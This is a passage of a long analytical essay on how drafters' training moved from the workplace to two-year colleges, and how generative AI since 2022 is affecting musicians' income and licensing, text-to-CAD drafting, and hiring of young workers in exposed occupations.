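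Apprenticeship still had official standing in the late 1960s. The Bureau of Apprenticeship and Training's *Apprenticeship and training standards for draftsmen* (1968) contains standards that the technical engineers' union developed and the agency recognized. But few people seem to have completed such a program. Neary and colleagues list 246 completed drafting apprenticeships in a year of the mid-1970s, compared with 29,317 completions in public vocational programs and 1,900 in private ones. The Bureau expected 16,500 openings for drafters a year, so apprentices could have filled only about 1.5 percent of them.

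Few drawing offices had CAD yet, so it can't have caused this. But public vocational programs included high school courses, so the figures don't show that college had replaced high school. The figures also leave out people who learned informally as tracers.

Employers probably had plenty of trained applicants to choose from. By the same numbers, vocational programs and apprenticeships together produced almost twice as many people as there were openings. That ratio probably overstates the surplus, because some graduates took other work and the Bureau did not count openings created by drafters who changed occupation. Still, an employer with several trained applicants had little reason to hire an untrained one.

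### Two years of college rather than four

The August 2025 edition of the Handbook lists the typical requirement as an associate of applied science in drafting or a related field. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, this degree takes about two years of full-time study at a community college or technical school, and a certificate or diploma usually takes less. The Department of Labor noted in the 2004 edition that most four-year colleges don't teach drafting.

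The 2025 edition also lists "none" for on-the-job training, meaning new drafters shouldn't need further training to become competent. A tracer in 1953 could learn the basics while earning a wage, but students now have to learn them before starting work.

The older guides describe routes into drafting but do not count the drafters who took each one, so it is difficult to trace how drafters' education changed over time. For recent years, CareerFitter's *Mechanical Drafters*, a page on a career-advice website, gives 61 percent for an associate's degree, 20 percent for a bachelor's and 8 percent for a certificate. These figures cover only mechanical drafters, and it is unclear whether they describe the education drafters have or the education their jobs require.

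About 38 percent of American workers had a bachelor's degree or higher in 2023, and only about one in ten had an associate's degree as their highest qualification. The comparison is rough, but if drafters had simply followed the general rise in schooling, more of them should have bachelor's degrees and far fewer should have associate's degrees. The general rise may have made employers expect more education, but it doesn't explain why drafters concentrated in two-year programs.

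A more likely reason is that schools had been building such programs for decades. In 1951–52 the country had about 64 technical institutes with more than 46,000 students, according to Rosen. It also had about 500 junior colleges, some of which trained technicians. New York's 11 two-year institutes charged state residents no tuition. Federal money for veterans' education also encouraged private schools to open, although a congressional committee found that many of them offered training of doubtful quality.

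These schools were often easier to enter than a four-year college. When the Bureau checked the requirements of 20 technical institutes in 1952, all preferred high school graduates, but 16 would accept some applicants without a diploma. Moving training from the workplace to technical institutes therefore didn't shut out everyone who had done badly at school.

### From drafter to engineer or architect

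In 1971 employers generally required new engineers to have a bachelor's degree, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971) reported that some drafters and engineering technicians still became engineers without one, after long experience and some college-level training.

This route stayed open partly because colleges did not produce enough engineers. The Bureau expected 73,400 openings for engineers a year between 1968 and 1980, but colleges awarded only 41,248 bachelor's degrees in engineering in 1969, and about 15 percent of engineering graduates went into other work. If past patterns continued, about half of the new engineers would have to come from other sources, including promoted technicians, immigrants and graduates in other subjects. The Bureau did not estimate how many would be drafters, so this route may have been important to employers but open to only a small share of drafters.

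The Handbook later described a narrower path from drafting into engineering and architecture. In 1992 it said drafters could enter these professions "with appropriate college courses". By 2004 it said they needed "appropriate college degrees", and the 2008 edition repeated this. The 2025 edition lists a bachelor's degree as the typical entry-level education for both professions.

A drafter with an associate's degree can build on it to become an engineer, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2008 that four-year colleges were more likely to accept credits from a community college than from a technical institute. Drafters who chose the more practical training of a technical institute might therefore have to repeat classes.

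Licensing rules are much older than CAD. Illinois began licensing architects in 1897, and Wyoming began licensing engineers in 1907. By 1971 every state required a license for engineers who offered their services to the public or whose work could affect life, health or property. Drafters were still becoming engineers then, so licensing alone had not prevented this. A drafter's path to a license depended largely on whether the state accepted experience in place of a degree, as California still does for both architects and engineers.

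Employers could also require a degree where the law did not. An engineer who works for a manufacturer often needs no license, but a drafter at the same company may be unable to get an engineering job without a bachelor's degree. The spread of cheap CAD coincided with the change in the Handbook's wording between 1992 and 2004, but it does not explain why an experienced drafter who had taken the necessary engineering courses should also need the degree.

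### How much of the change came from harder work?

CAD made some drafting jobs harder. The 1992 Handbook noted that a drafter who used CAD needed to know everything a traditional drafter knew, plus the software. The 2004 edition added that CAD had made drafting more complex and would limit demand for less skilled drafters. By 2008 the Bureau expected easier software to let other technical staff do simple drawings. That could leave drafters with the harder work.

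But learning CAD took much less time than a two-year degree. Experienced drafters usually became proficient within a year, while earning a wage. A beginner also has to learn how to make a correct drawing, but that was true before CAD too.

The education required of drafters doesn't seem to have risen more than that of technicians who did little drawing, as it should have if CAD were the main cause. In 1953 Rosen listed two years of training for draftsmen and for laboratory and electronic technicians. In 2025 the Bureau listed an associate's degree for drafters and for civil, electrical and mechanical engineering technicians. The comparison is imperfect because computers changed technicians' work too.

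Entry requirements don't always rise, as surveying shows. In 1980 the most common preparation for surveyors and surveying technicians was courses after high school combined with extensive on-the-job training. By 2025 surveyors typically needed a bachelor's degree, but surveying and mapping technicians needed only a high school diploma. The 1980 description covered both jobs together, so the technicians' requirement may not have fallen, but it evidently did not follow the general rise in schooling.

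The best direct evidence that computers can raise skill requirements comes from factories. For *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (2007), Ann Bartel, Casey Ichniowski and Kathryn Shaw surveyed 212 American valve-making plants and studied changes between 1997 and 2002. Plants that bought new computerized equipment needed less time to set up, run and inspect a job, and they moved toward customized products. They also began to need machine operators with better technical and problem-solving skills.

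Because the study compares plants in one narrow industry, differences between industries can't explain its results. But it covers machine operators rather than drafters, and workers can improve their problem-solving skills without college. The plants also adopted new personnel practices to support these skills. Many employers likewise retrained their own drafters when they introduced CAD, so harder work alone doesn't explain why schools took over training beginners.

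### Recessions and credential inflation

Employers may also ask for more education because a recession gives them more applicants. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn tested this in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), using nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They compared cities where the 2008 recession was severe with cities where it was milder, which excluded the effects of nationwide changes such as the growth of college education.

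The share of job advertisements stating an education requirement rose about 5 percentage points more in a hard-hit city than in one the recession had barely touched. Much of the difference remained at the end of 2015. If employers had raised their requirements only because they had many applicants, they should have lowered them as workers became scarce. Requirements also rose more where companies invested more in new equipment. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession made employers change their technology faster.

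This could have happened in drafting too. A company that dismissed its manual drafters in the recession of the early 1980s or early 1990s might have bought CAD and then advertised for college-trained replacements. No comparable collection of advertisements from those years exists to test this. This explanation also can't account for why employers first preferred college training, because they already did in the 1960s, when technicians were in short supply.

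Joseph Fuller and Manjari Raman's *Dismissed by Degrees* (2017) makes a stronger case for credential inflation. They analyzed more than 26 million job advertisements and surveyed 600 business and personnel executives. In 2015, 67 percent of advertisements for production supervisors asked for a college degree, but only 16 percent of employed production supervisors had one. Fuller and Raman estimate that credential inflation could affect more than six million jobs.

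The gap between 67 and 16 percent probably overstates the problem. Job advertisements cover only new hires, while many supervisors started when fewer people had degrees. The work may also have changed since then, and employers sometimes hire people who don't meet the stated requirements. But if most current supervisors do the job well without a degree, it is hard to argue that every new supervisor needs one.

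Drafting fits this pattern less well because a drafting program teaches the work itself, whereas a bachelor's degree in almost any subject might satisfy an employer looking for a supervisor. According to the 2004 Handbook, employers most wanted drafting and mechanical drawing skills, technical knowledge and a solid background in CAD. The requirement therefore looks more like training that moved from the workplace to college than pure credential inflation. Inflation may still account for part of it, because some drafters enter with a shorter certificate, which suggests that their jobs don't require the extra courses in an associate's degree.

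Pay gives little sign that drafting has become more demanding in recent years. The median drafter earned about 41 percent more than the median American worker in 2010 and 32 percent more in 2024. Drafting may still have come to require more skill during the 1980s and 1990s, and weaker demand could have held down drafters' pay even if their work became harder.

### Dropping degree requirements

Some employers have since removed degree requirements from their advertisements, but this has had little effect on hiring. Matt Sigelman, Joseph Fuller and Alex Martin's *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024) compared the people hired for about 11,300 jobs at large companies before and after the companies dropped the requirement. The share of new employees without a bachelor's degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Because few jobs had changed their requirements, the policy affected fewer than one in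 700 hires nationally.

About 45 percent of the companies changed their advertisements without meaningfully changing whom they hired. A manager can still prefer a graduate when the advertisement doesn't ask for one. Other companies hired noticeably more people without degrees, so such policies can work if managers change how they choose applicants.

These results concern bachelor's degrees, which most drafting jobs don't require. The Handbook listed an associate's degree as the typical requirement for drafters in both 2012 and August 2025. Removing that requirement would also do little for beginners unless employers or others taught them to draft. An employer that wants a production supervisor can promote an experienced factory worker, but a high school graduate who has never made a technical drawing needs training before starting work as a drafter.

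### Who lost a way into technical work

CAD explains little of employers' preference for two years of training after high school. Employers already had that preference in 1953, and in the 1960s they acted on it whenever they could find enough graduates. Formal apprenticeship had also become rare before most offices bought a computer.

CAD better explains the loss of beginners' jobs. It reduced the copying and correcting that had made untrained people useful to employers from the start, and it required newcomers to know software. Together these changes probably turned a common preference for college training into something close to a requirement. The available evidence doesn't allow a precise estimate of how much CAD contributed, partly because community colleges were expanding at the same time and would have drawn training away from employers anyway.

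The people who lost most were probably those who needed a wage while they learned. In 1965 a third of new technicians had moved up from other jobs, and a young person could still start in a drawing office after high school. Evening classes let some people attend college while they worked, and almost half of the students at technical institutes in 1951 were taking evening or special courses. But a worker who studies drafting at night now has to earn a living from some other job, which gives them no experience in a drawing office.

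Drafters who hoped to become engineers or architects lost a second opportunity. A bachelor's degree takes about two more years of full-time study after an associate's degree, if the college accepts all their earlier credits. For many people that means giving up a drafter's salary or studying part-time for several years. High school graduates can still enter some related fields without college, including surveying and mapping, but technicians in those fields usually earn less than drafters.

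## Generative AI in music and drafting, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, musicians and drafters began competing with programs that turn a written description into finished work. Song generators produce complete recordings, and text-to-CAD programs produce three-dimensional models. In music, lawsuits and union contracts already show who earns money from these programs, but lost work is harder to measure in either occupation.

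### What song generators do

Most of the lawsuits concern two music generators, Suno and Udio. A user types a style, a mood or some lyrics, and the program returns a song with instruments and vocals. Its makers train it on a huge number of recordings, and it learns which sounds go with which descriptions. An orchestra still had to record a film's score once. A generator can produce a song without a new recording session, although it depends on the musicians who played on its training recordings.

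Suno released its sixth version on September 9, 2026. According to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026), users can start from text, audio, images or video, and can change one section or one line of lyrics without regenerating the whole song. Such edits make the program more useful for commercial work, where clients often ask for small changes.

AI-generated songs can sound very close to existing ones. In their lawsuit against Suno, record companies said a prompt for energetic 1950s rock and roll with a male singer-guitarist produced 29 outputs that evoked Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". The companies chose this example to support their case, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users get such close imitations.

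### Many uploads, few listeners

The best public figures on AI-generated music uploads come from Deezer, a French streaming service that detects and labels AI-generated tracks. In April 2026 it received almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44 percent of new uploads. By June the number was about 90,000, and on the busiest days more than half of new uploads were AI-generated, according to PCWPlus's *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

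These tracks drew only 1 to 3 percent of listening on Deezer, and as many as 85 percent of those plays may have been fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload tracks and use fake plays to collect royalties. If 85 percent of the plays were fake, real listening to AI music was about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

Streaming services usually divide a pool of money according to each track's share of plays. If every real play of an AI track replaced a play of human music, musicians and their labels would lose $1.50 to $4.50 of every $1,000 in the pool. They would lose $10 to $30 if the service also paid for the fake plays. Deezer leaves fake plays out of its royalty calculations and now deletes the tracks involved.

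Deezer's figures may understate how much people listen to AI music on other services, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. It had excluded more than 42 million by October 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services that month, nearly 57 percent already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists. That share doesn't measure how much AI music they played, but it shows that such tracks reach a wide audience.

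Many of these listeners probably didn't know. Deezer commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, and *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. 54 percent of respondents found it unacceptable for a favorite artist to make a whole track with little human involvement, while 45 percent accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Such answers are weak evidence of what people will pay for. More than three million Americans signed coupons in favor of live theater music in the 1930s, but the orchestras didn't return.

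### Background, advertising and session work

Streaming figures also leave out the work that generators could most easily replace. An advertising agency that needs thirty seconds of cheerful guitar usually cares more about the mood, length and price than about who plays. If it uses a generator, a composer and perhaps a few players lose work, but Deezer's figures don't change. The same is true of background music for shops and online videos, though live engagements such as weddings are much safer.

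This reasoning suggests where losses are likely, but not how large they have been. Most of the strong claims come from people with a stake in the outcome. Relix's *Independent Musicians Submit “We Need a Union” Petition* quotes a petition in which independent musicians asked the musicians' union for new rights and said recording musicians face "mass displacement" from generative AI. The record companies were suing the generators' makers when they warned that AI recordings could overrun the market for human ones. In Deezer's survey, 69 percent of people thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, but that measures public opinion rather than income.

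The official job counts don't help much either. They include church organists and orchestral violinists, so a sharp fall in advertising sessions could go unnoticed in the total. The 2024 count also came before the newest generators.

Film studios' records could provide a better test. Under their union agreement, studios file forms showing how many hours they pay recording musicians for. A fall in hours per film would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because studios can also move scoring work abroad. The agreement lets each studio move up to 7,000 hours a year without a penalty if it has earned them by recording music for foreign films in the United States or Canada.

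### From lawsuits to licenses

Universal, Warner and other record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 for copying recordings to train their generators. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio the next month and with Suno a few days later. By September 2026 Universal had still not settled with Suno, and Sony had not settled with either company, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*.

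The remaining case against Suno has become much larger. The original complaint listed 560 recordings, but the record companies later said they had learned that Suno used millions of theirs, and they tried to add about 61,000 to the case. The judge said these belonged in a parallel case, so Universal and Sony filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

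Suno's chief executive says the new models contain no data from Universal or Sony. The two companies argue that Suno indirectly trained the models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno also disputes a Munich court's ruling in a case involving GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). In October, the music company Reservoir sued Suno and, in a separate suit, Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude (Music Business Worldwide, 2026, *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell*).

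*Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno trains on licensed music under its agreement with Warner. ArtistDirect adds that Suno has similar licenses from BMG and Believe, and that all three companies receive a share of Suno's revenue. They decide how much of that share to pass on to artists. The financial terms and the names of the artists who have consented are secret.

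A license therefore doesn't guarantee that a guitarist on a licensed recording will receive anything. In June 2026, groups representing artists and songwriters published an open letter demanding the right to refuse AI uses of their music. They also wanted commitments about future income while the business was still new, according to Complete Music Update (2026). The record companies have sometimes preferred to postpone such questions.

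### Do musicians get a share?

The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and two Warner labels in June 2026, arguing that their licenses broke its recording contract. The clause at issue covers "new use", meaning use of a recording for a purpose outside the contract. The union's *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) traces such clauses back to the 1940s.

If a company puts a recording to a new use, it must pay the musicians what they would have earned if they had made the recording for that purpose. For example, if a song from an album goes into a film, the union's film agreement sets the payment. The company must also tell the union which recordings it licensed, to whom and for what use. For video games and some other uses, the contract instead gives musicians a percentage of the licensing income.

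Universal points out that the clause sets no rate and instead takes it from whichever union agreement covers the new use. Universal says no agreement covers AI, so it owes nothing. The history of the video game terms partly supports its view. Warner's lawyer said those terms came out of a dispute over whether any union agreement covered such licenses, which the two sides resolved by bargaining, though the lawyer called that dispute "dissimilar".

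Under this reading, however, a clause about new uses would oddly pay musicians nothing for any use too new to have a negotiated rate. The union also argues that the contract's rules on sampling (reusing part of a recording in another song) provide a rate for some of what the generators do. This argument is more convincing for Udio's planned remixing service, where users start from a particular recording, than for a model that has learned from millions of songs and produces new sounds.

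The union's strongest point may be about notice, since a company can list the recordings it licensed even if nobody has agreed on a price. At a hearing in July, Judge Edgardo Ramos asked why the companies shouldn't pay for music they were presumably benefiting from, but in mid-September he was still considering whether to dismiss the case. If it goes ahead, the companies may have to disclose their licenses, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). If he dismisses it, the union will have to win any payment through bargaining.

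The two sides were already bargaining over a new recording contract. The old one ran to the end of January 2026, and they extended it through July (American Federation of Musicians, *Sound Recording –Single Project Short Form Letter of Agreement (Extended)*, 2026). Talks began in January. The union named AI as one of its two priorities, along with better pay and benefits (American Federation of Musicians, *AFM Rally for AI Protections & Fair Pay*, 2026).

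In October the union started a public campaign called Human Made, Human Paid. It wants musicians to be able to refuse AI training on their recordings, and to receive credit and payment if they agree. It also wants them to share in the companies' licensing deals, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’*. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) reports that the talks were due to resume on November 3 with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records.

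### Contracts that already set a price

Film musicians and recording singers already have contracts with AI terms, and under both contracts only humans count as musicians or singers. The musicians' terms are in the American Federation of Musicians' *Basic Theatrical Motion Picture Agreement of 2024* (2024). SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents singers and actors, summarizes the singers' terms in *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025).

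| Who is covered | What the company does | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Film musicians | Makes AI music from their recording for the same film | Three hours' pay to each musician per 15 minutes of AI music |
| Film musicians | Turns one player's recording into AI music that sounds like one player | Two session fees per 15 minutes |
| Film musicians | Uses a recording from a different film | One of the payments above, plus one session fee per 15 minutes |
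| Session singers | Releases a track with a digital copy of the singer's voice | At least the rate for three "sides", a unit of recorded music, per project |
| Singers in general | Releases a track with a wholly synthetic voice | Streaming royalties to a distribution fund, as if a person had sung |

The film agreement bases payment on the number of musicians the studio recorded, not the number the AI music replaces. Suppose a violinist records a short melody, and a generator turns it into an hour of music that sounds like an orchestra. The violinist receives three hours' pay for each 15-minute block, or 12 hours' pay in total. If 50 musicians had recorded the melody, the studio would owe 600 hours' pay for the same hour.

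Studios therefore have a reason to record as few people as possible. They may also be able to avoid these payments, because the terms apply only when a studio gives the generator a particular piece of music that union musicians recorded under the agreement on or after July 7, 2024. Music made from a text prompt alone seems to fall outside them. For each 15-minute payment, the studio also gets credit for three of the scoring hours that the union's television agreement requires.

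Unlike film musicians, singers have a right to refuse the release of a copy of their voice. A record company needs their written consent first, and it generally has to ask separately for each project. The singers' contract expires at the end of 2026, so the union will soon have to defend these terms in new negotiations.

The payment for synthetic voices is the closest match to the recording funds of the 1940s, because the company pays into a fund even though nobody sang. But the 1940s funds collected money on ordinary records and spent it on live performances, often by musicians who had not played on those records. The film agreement pays the people whose recordings the studio used, which is closer to what the Los Angeles recording musicians demanded in the 1950s.

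### How a description becomes a CAD model

Some generators produce only the outer surface of an object as a mesh of small triangles. This may be good enough for a video game but is awkward for engineering, because an engineer can't simply select a hole and change its diameter. A text-to-CAD program for engineers produces a list of CAD commands instead, such as drawing a rectangle, giving it a thickness and cutting four holes. General-purpose language models can also write these commands as computer code.

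The CAD software then runs the commands. If one fails, perhaps because an outline isn't closed, the model can use the error message to try again. The drafter gets a part with editable dimensions, much like one drawn manually in the same software. Some programs also accept a sketch or photograph, but a photograph has no reliable scale and doesn't show the back of the object, so the user still has to supply some measurements.

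A command that runs without an error can still produce a useless part. A common way to score these programs is to measure how much the generated shape overlaps with the correct one:

overlap = volume in both shapes / volume in either shape

A 100 by 60 by 10 millimeter steel plate might need four 9-millimeter holes for 8-millimeter bolts. If the program makes the holes 7 millimeters wide, the overlap with the correct shape is still 98.3 percent, but none of the bolts will fit. A high average score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a workshop could use the parts.

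Other mistakes concern manufacturing. A design may have a sharp inside corner that a round cutting tool can't reach, or a wall too thin to survive machining. In a building, a duct might run through a beam even though each looks correct on its own.

The value of a generator depends heavily on how often such mistakes get past the checker. Suppose a drafter needs 60 minutes to model a part. With a generator, writing the description and checking the result take 12 minutes, but in 30 percent of cases the drafter has to start again by hand. The average time is then:

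12 + 0.3 × 60 = 30 minutes

If a drafting office saves half an hour per part by using a generator, but 1 percent of the parts contain an unnoticed error that later takes 50 hours to fix, the errors add an average of half an hour per part and cancel the saving. These numbers are only illustrative, but generators may make an experienced checker more valuable. Beginners, however, normally learn on the simple parts that a generator handles most easily.

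### Has AI reduced the number of drafters?

The official count of drafters fell 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, while text-to-CAD programs were improving, but the decline doesn't follow the pattern we would expect if those programs had caused it.

The number of mechanical drafters fell by 2 percent, less than in any other drafting specialty. If text-to-CAD tools had caused the job losses, mechanical drafters should have lost the most, because most text-to-CAD research has been about mechanical parts. Sampling error could explain some of the difference between specialties. Other kinds of AI may also have affected architects' offices, and the figures don't cover 2026.

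The totals also can't show whether beginners are finding it harder to get hired. Employers could have made the whole cut without dismissing anyone, by not replacing most of the drafters who left. To find out whether they did, we would need the ages of the drafters in each year's count, or records of how many newcomers each firm hired before and after it started using AI.

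## Which earlier patterns hold for generative AI and knowledge work

Unlike the official count of drafters, American payroll records include workers' ages, and they cover hundreds of occupations. Economists have used such records to study what has happened to office workers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of these studies rank occupations by AI exposure, the share of their tasks that AI systems can do or speed up. High exposure doesn't mean that jobs will disappear, because AI may help a worker with a task instead of taking it over.

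### How fast jobs disappear

Theater musicians lost half their jobs within a few years because one recording could serve every theater with sound equipment. Drafters' jobs disappeared slowly because each office had to buy computers, retrain people and change how engineers and drafters divided the work. Generative AI resembles both cases. A developer can release a new model to all its customers on the same day, and those customers need little new equipment. But a customer such as an insurance company still has to decide which parts of a claim the model should handle and who will check the results.

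French firms seem to be at this second stage. In a Banque de France survey from early 2026, 67 percent of firms with 20 or more employees reported using generative AI (Genre and Parpais 2026). Only 31 percent of these users had seen productivity gains, or about one firm in five overall. Asked about obstacles to using AI more, 38 percent said the main one was a lack of uses for it. Genre and Parpais conclude that firms now have less trouble adopting AI than organizing their work to benefit from it.

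American employment also shows no sudden collapse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a time. After ChatGPT's release, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

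Call centers are a better place to look for rapid losses, because a chatbot can sometimes handle an entire conversation, much as a soundtrack replaced an entire performance. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call center workers worldwide has fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak. The table compares this decline with the earlier cases.

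| Group | Period | Total change | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American theater musicians paying the union tax | 1928–29 to 1930–31 | −50% | −30% |
| American drafters | 1984 to 2000 | −9% | −0.6% |
| Call center workers worldwide | December 2023 to mid-2026 | −5.3% | −2% |
| Americans in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations | November 2022 to June 2026 | +4% | +1% |

Call center jobs are therefore disappearing faster than drafting jobs did, but far more slowly than theater musicians' jobs did. AI plausibly caused at least part of the decline. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to rise and fall with other office employment, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing. The decline is also getting steeper. Still, Revelio Labs relies heavily on online professional profiles, which may represent call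 center workers poorly, and companies may have had other reasons to cut these jobs.

Outsourcing employment has not declined overall in the Philippines, a center of the industry. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing there employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, including information technology and back-office workers as well as call center staff. By the industry association's count, it added about 60,000 workers that year, or roughly 3 percent. Call center work could also move to the Philippines from richer countries, where the decline in call center jobs began, even while the number of those jobs falls worldwide.

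### Newcomers and experienced workers

The American averages conceal a large difference by age. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The comparison is:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of these young people in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew about 10 percent.

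Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, whether through dismissal or resignation, and this decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Telephone companies did something similar in the 1920s, when they almost stopped training new operators but kept many experienced ones.

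Higher interest rates, rather than AI, could explain the fall in hiring, since they began rising a few months before ChatGPT appeared. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. The gap for young workers was 18 percentage points, and it stayed the same after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation was to interest rates. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations also made little difference.

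Education matters more. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the gap to 9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of 1. The smaller estimate is better if young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be especially good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

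The pandemic complicates the timing too. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline could be a return to normal. That return was nearly complete by November 2022, so it can't explain why the gap kept growing for more than three years afterward.

A larger problem is that the payroll sample includes too many large firms and too many workers in exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey by the Census Bureau. The survey estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gap. The 19 percent figure is therefore probably too high for the United States as a whole.

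Government employment records give the payroll study some support. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth of these state-industry groups, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. However, hiring fell immediately, before most firms could have reorganized their work around AI. Either managers left positions vacant because they expected AI to do the work, or something else caused at least the initial decline.

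AI World summarizes another American study, by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, which used data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. The study counted firms as adopting AI if they advertised for people to integrate it into the business. From early 2023, these firms sharply slowed their hiring of junior workers, while the number of senior workers they employed kept growing. The timing raises the same doubt, and firms that advertise for AI specialists may also differ from others in ways that affect whom they hire.

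How people use AI is better evidence of its role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude use, which distinguish requests to do a task from requests for help with it. A rise of one standard deviation in requests to do a task was associated with a fall in employment of 10 percent among people aged 22 to 25, about 4 percent among those aged 26 to 30, and less among older workers. Interest rates or a general surplus of graduates would not obviously produce this pattern, though the study doesn't establish that AI caused it.

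### Young workers in France, Canada and Norway

France has seen a similar change in hiring. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study published in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined government records of permanent contracts. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main figures for people aged 21 to 29. By March 2026, permanent hires had fallen 28 percent since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The most exposed occupations were hiring about 75,000 fewer young people a year.

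Much of this fall reflects lower turnover. The number of young people whose permanent contracts ended fell by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 6 percent in the least exposed. Suppose firms used to hire 100 young people into the most exposed occupations each year and lose 100. They would now hire 72 and lose 77, a net loss of only five people a year, but applicants would find 28 fewer openings. The small net loss may be why the study found no clear difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

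Canadian evidence is less consistent with an effect of AI. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Some of the trends they describe began before generative AI was widely available. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have hired less since then regardless of exposure, and that almost 90 percent of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. A newer Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, came to the same conclusion about young people.

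In Canada, the main problem still seems to be slow hiring. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mainly because people without work took longer to find it. Workers in these occupations were about as likely to lose or leave a job as anyone else. But 2019 was three years before ChatGPT was released, so other causes must explain some of the rise.

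Long records help separate older trends from newer ones. Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono followed Norwegian workers from 2015. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*, they could not conclude that AI had caused the changes they saw, though they found signs that entering exposed occupations might become harder. ProMarket describes a paper by Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues that attributes slower hiring of the youngest workers to AI, especially in exposed occupations that employ many young women. Telephone operating was also an exposed occupation that employed many young women.

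The split between newcomers and experienced workers is fairly well established in the United States and France, but its cause is uncertain. Strong job protection can't be the whole reason, because American employers can dismiss most workers easily but still adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people.

### Who gets the jobs that grow

Sound film created work for projectionists, but dismissed musicians had almost no way to get those jobs. Former call center workers face a similar problem. Better-paid office work is growing in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, but only 10.8 percent of call center workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data. Median pay rose 7 to 13 percent for those moves. Half of those who changed jobs went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

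These figures need a comparison group, because perhaps only a tenth of call center workers reached the better jobs before chatbots too. The figures also cover everyone who changed jobs, including people who left by choice, so they don't measure what displaced workers lost.

*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) compares French firms before and after they adopted AI. Sales generally rose after adoption, and so did employment, even in occupations that other researchers had classified as replaceable. But employment rose with some uses of AI, such as computer security, and fell with others, such as administrative work. A former administrative assistant usually can't take a job in computer security without long training.

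In the American payroll data, the employment gains from AI that helps people with their work went mainly to experienced workers. A one-standard-deviation increase in such use was associated with about 2 percent higher employment among people aged 41 to 49, but no clear gain among those aged 22 to 25.

Young Americans also found work in less exposed occupations, but not quite enough to make up the loss. In November 2022, the two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57 percent of the sample's workers aged 22 to 25, so an 11 percent fall there eliminated about 6 percent of the age group's jobs. Growth in other occupations replaced most of those jobs. The group's total employment still fell by about 2 percent, while employment in every older group grew. By contrast, young women's employment did not fall measurably after cities switched to dial telephones.

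### Do employers ask for more?

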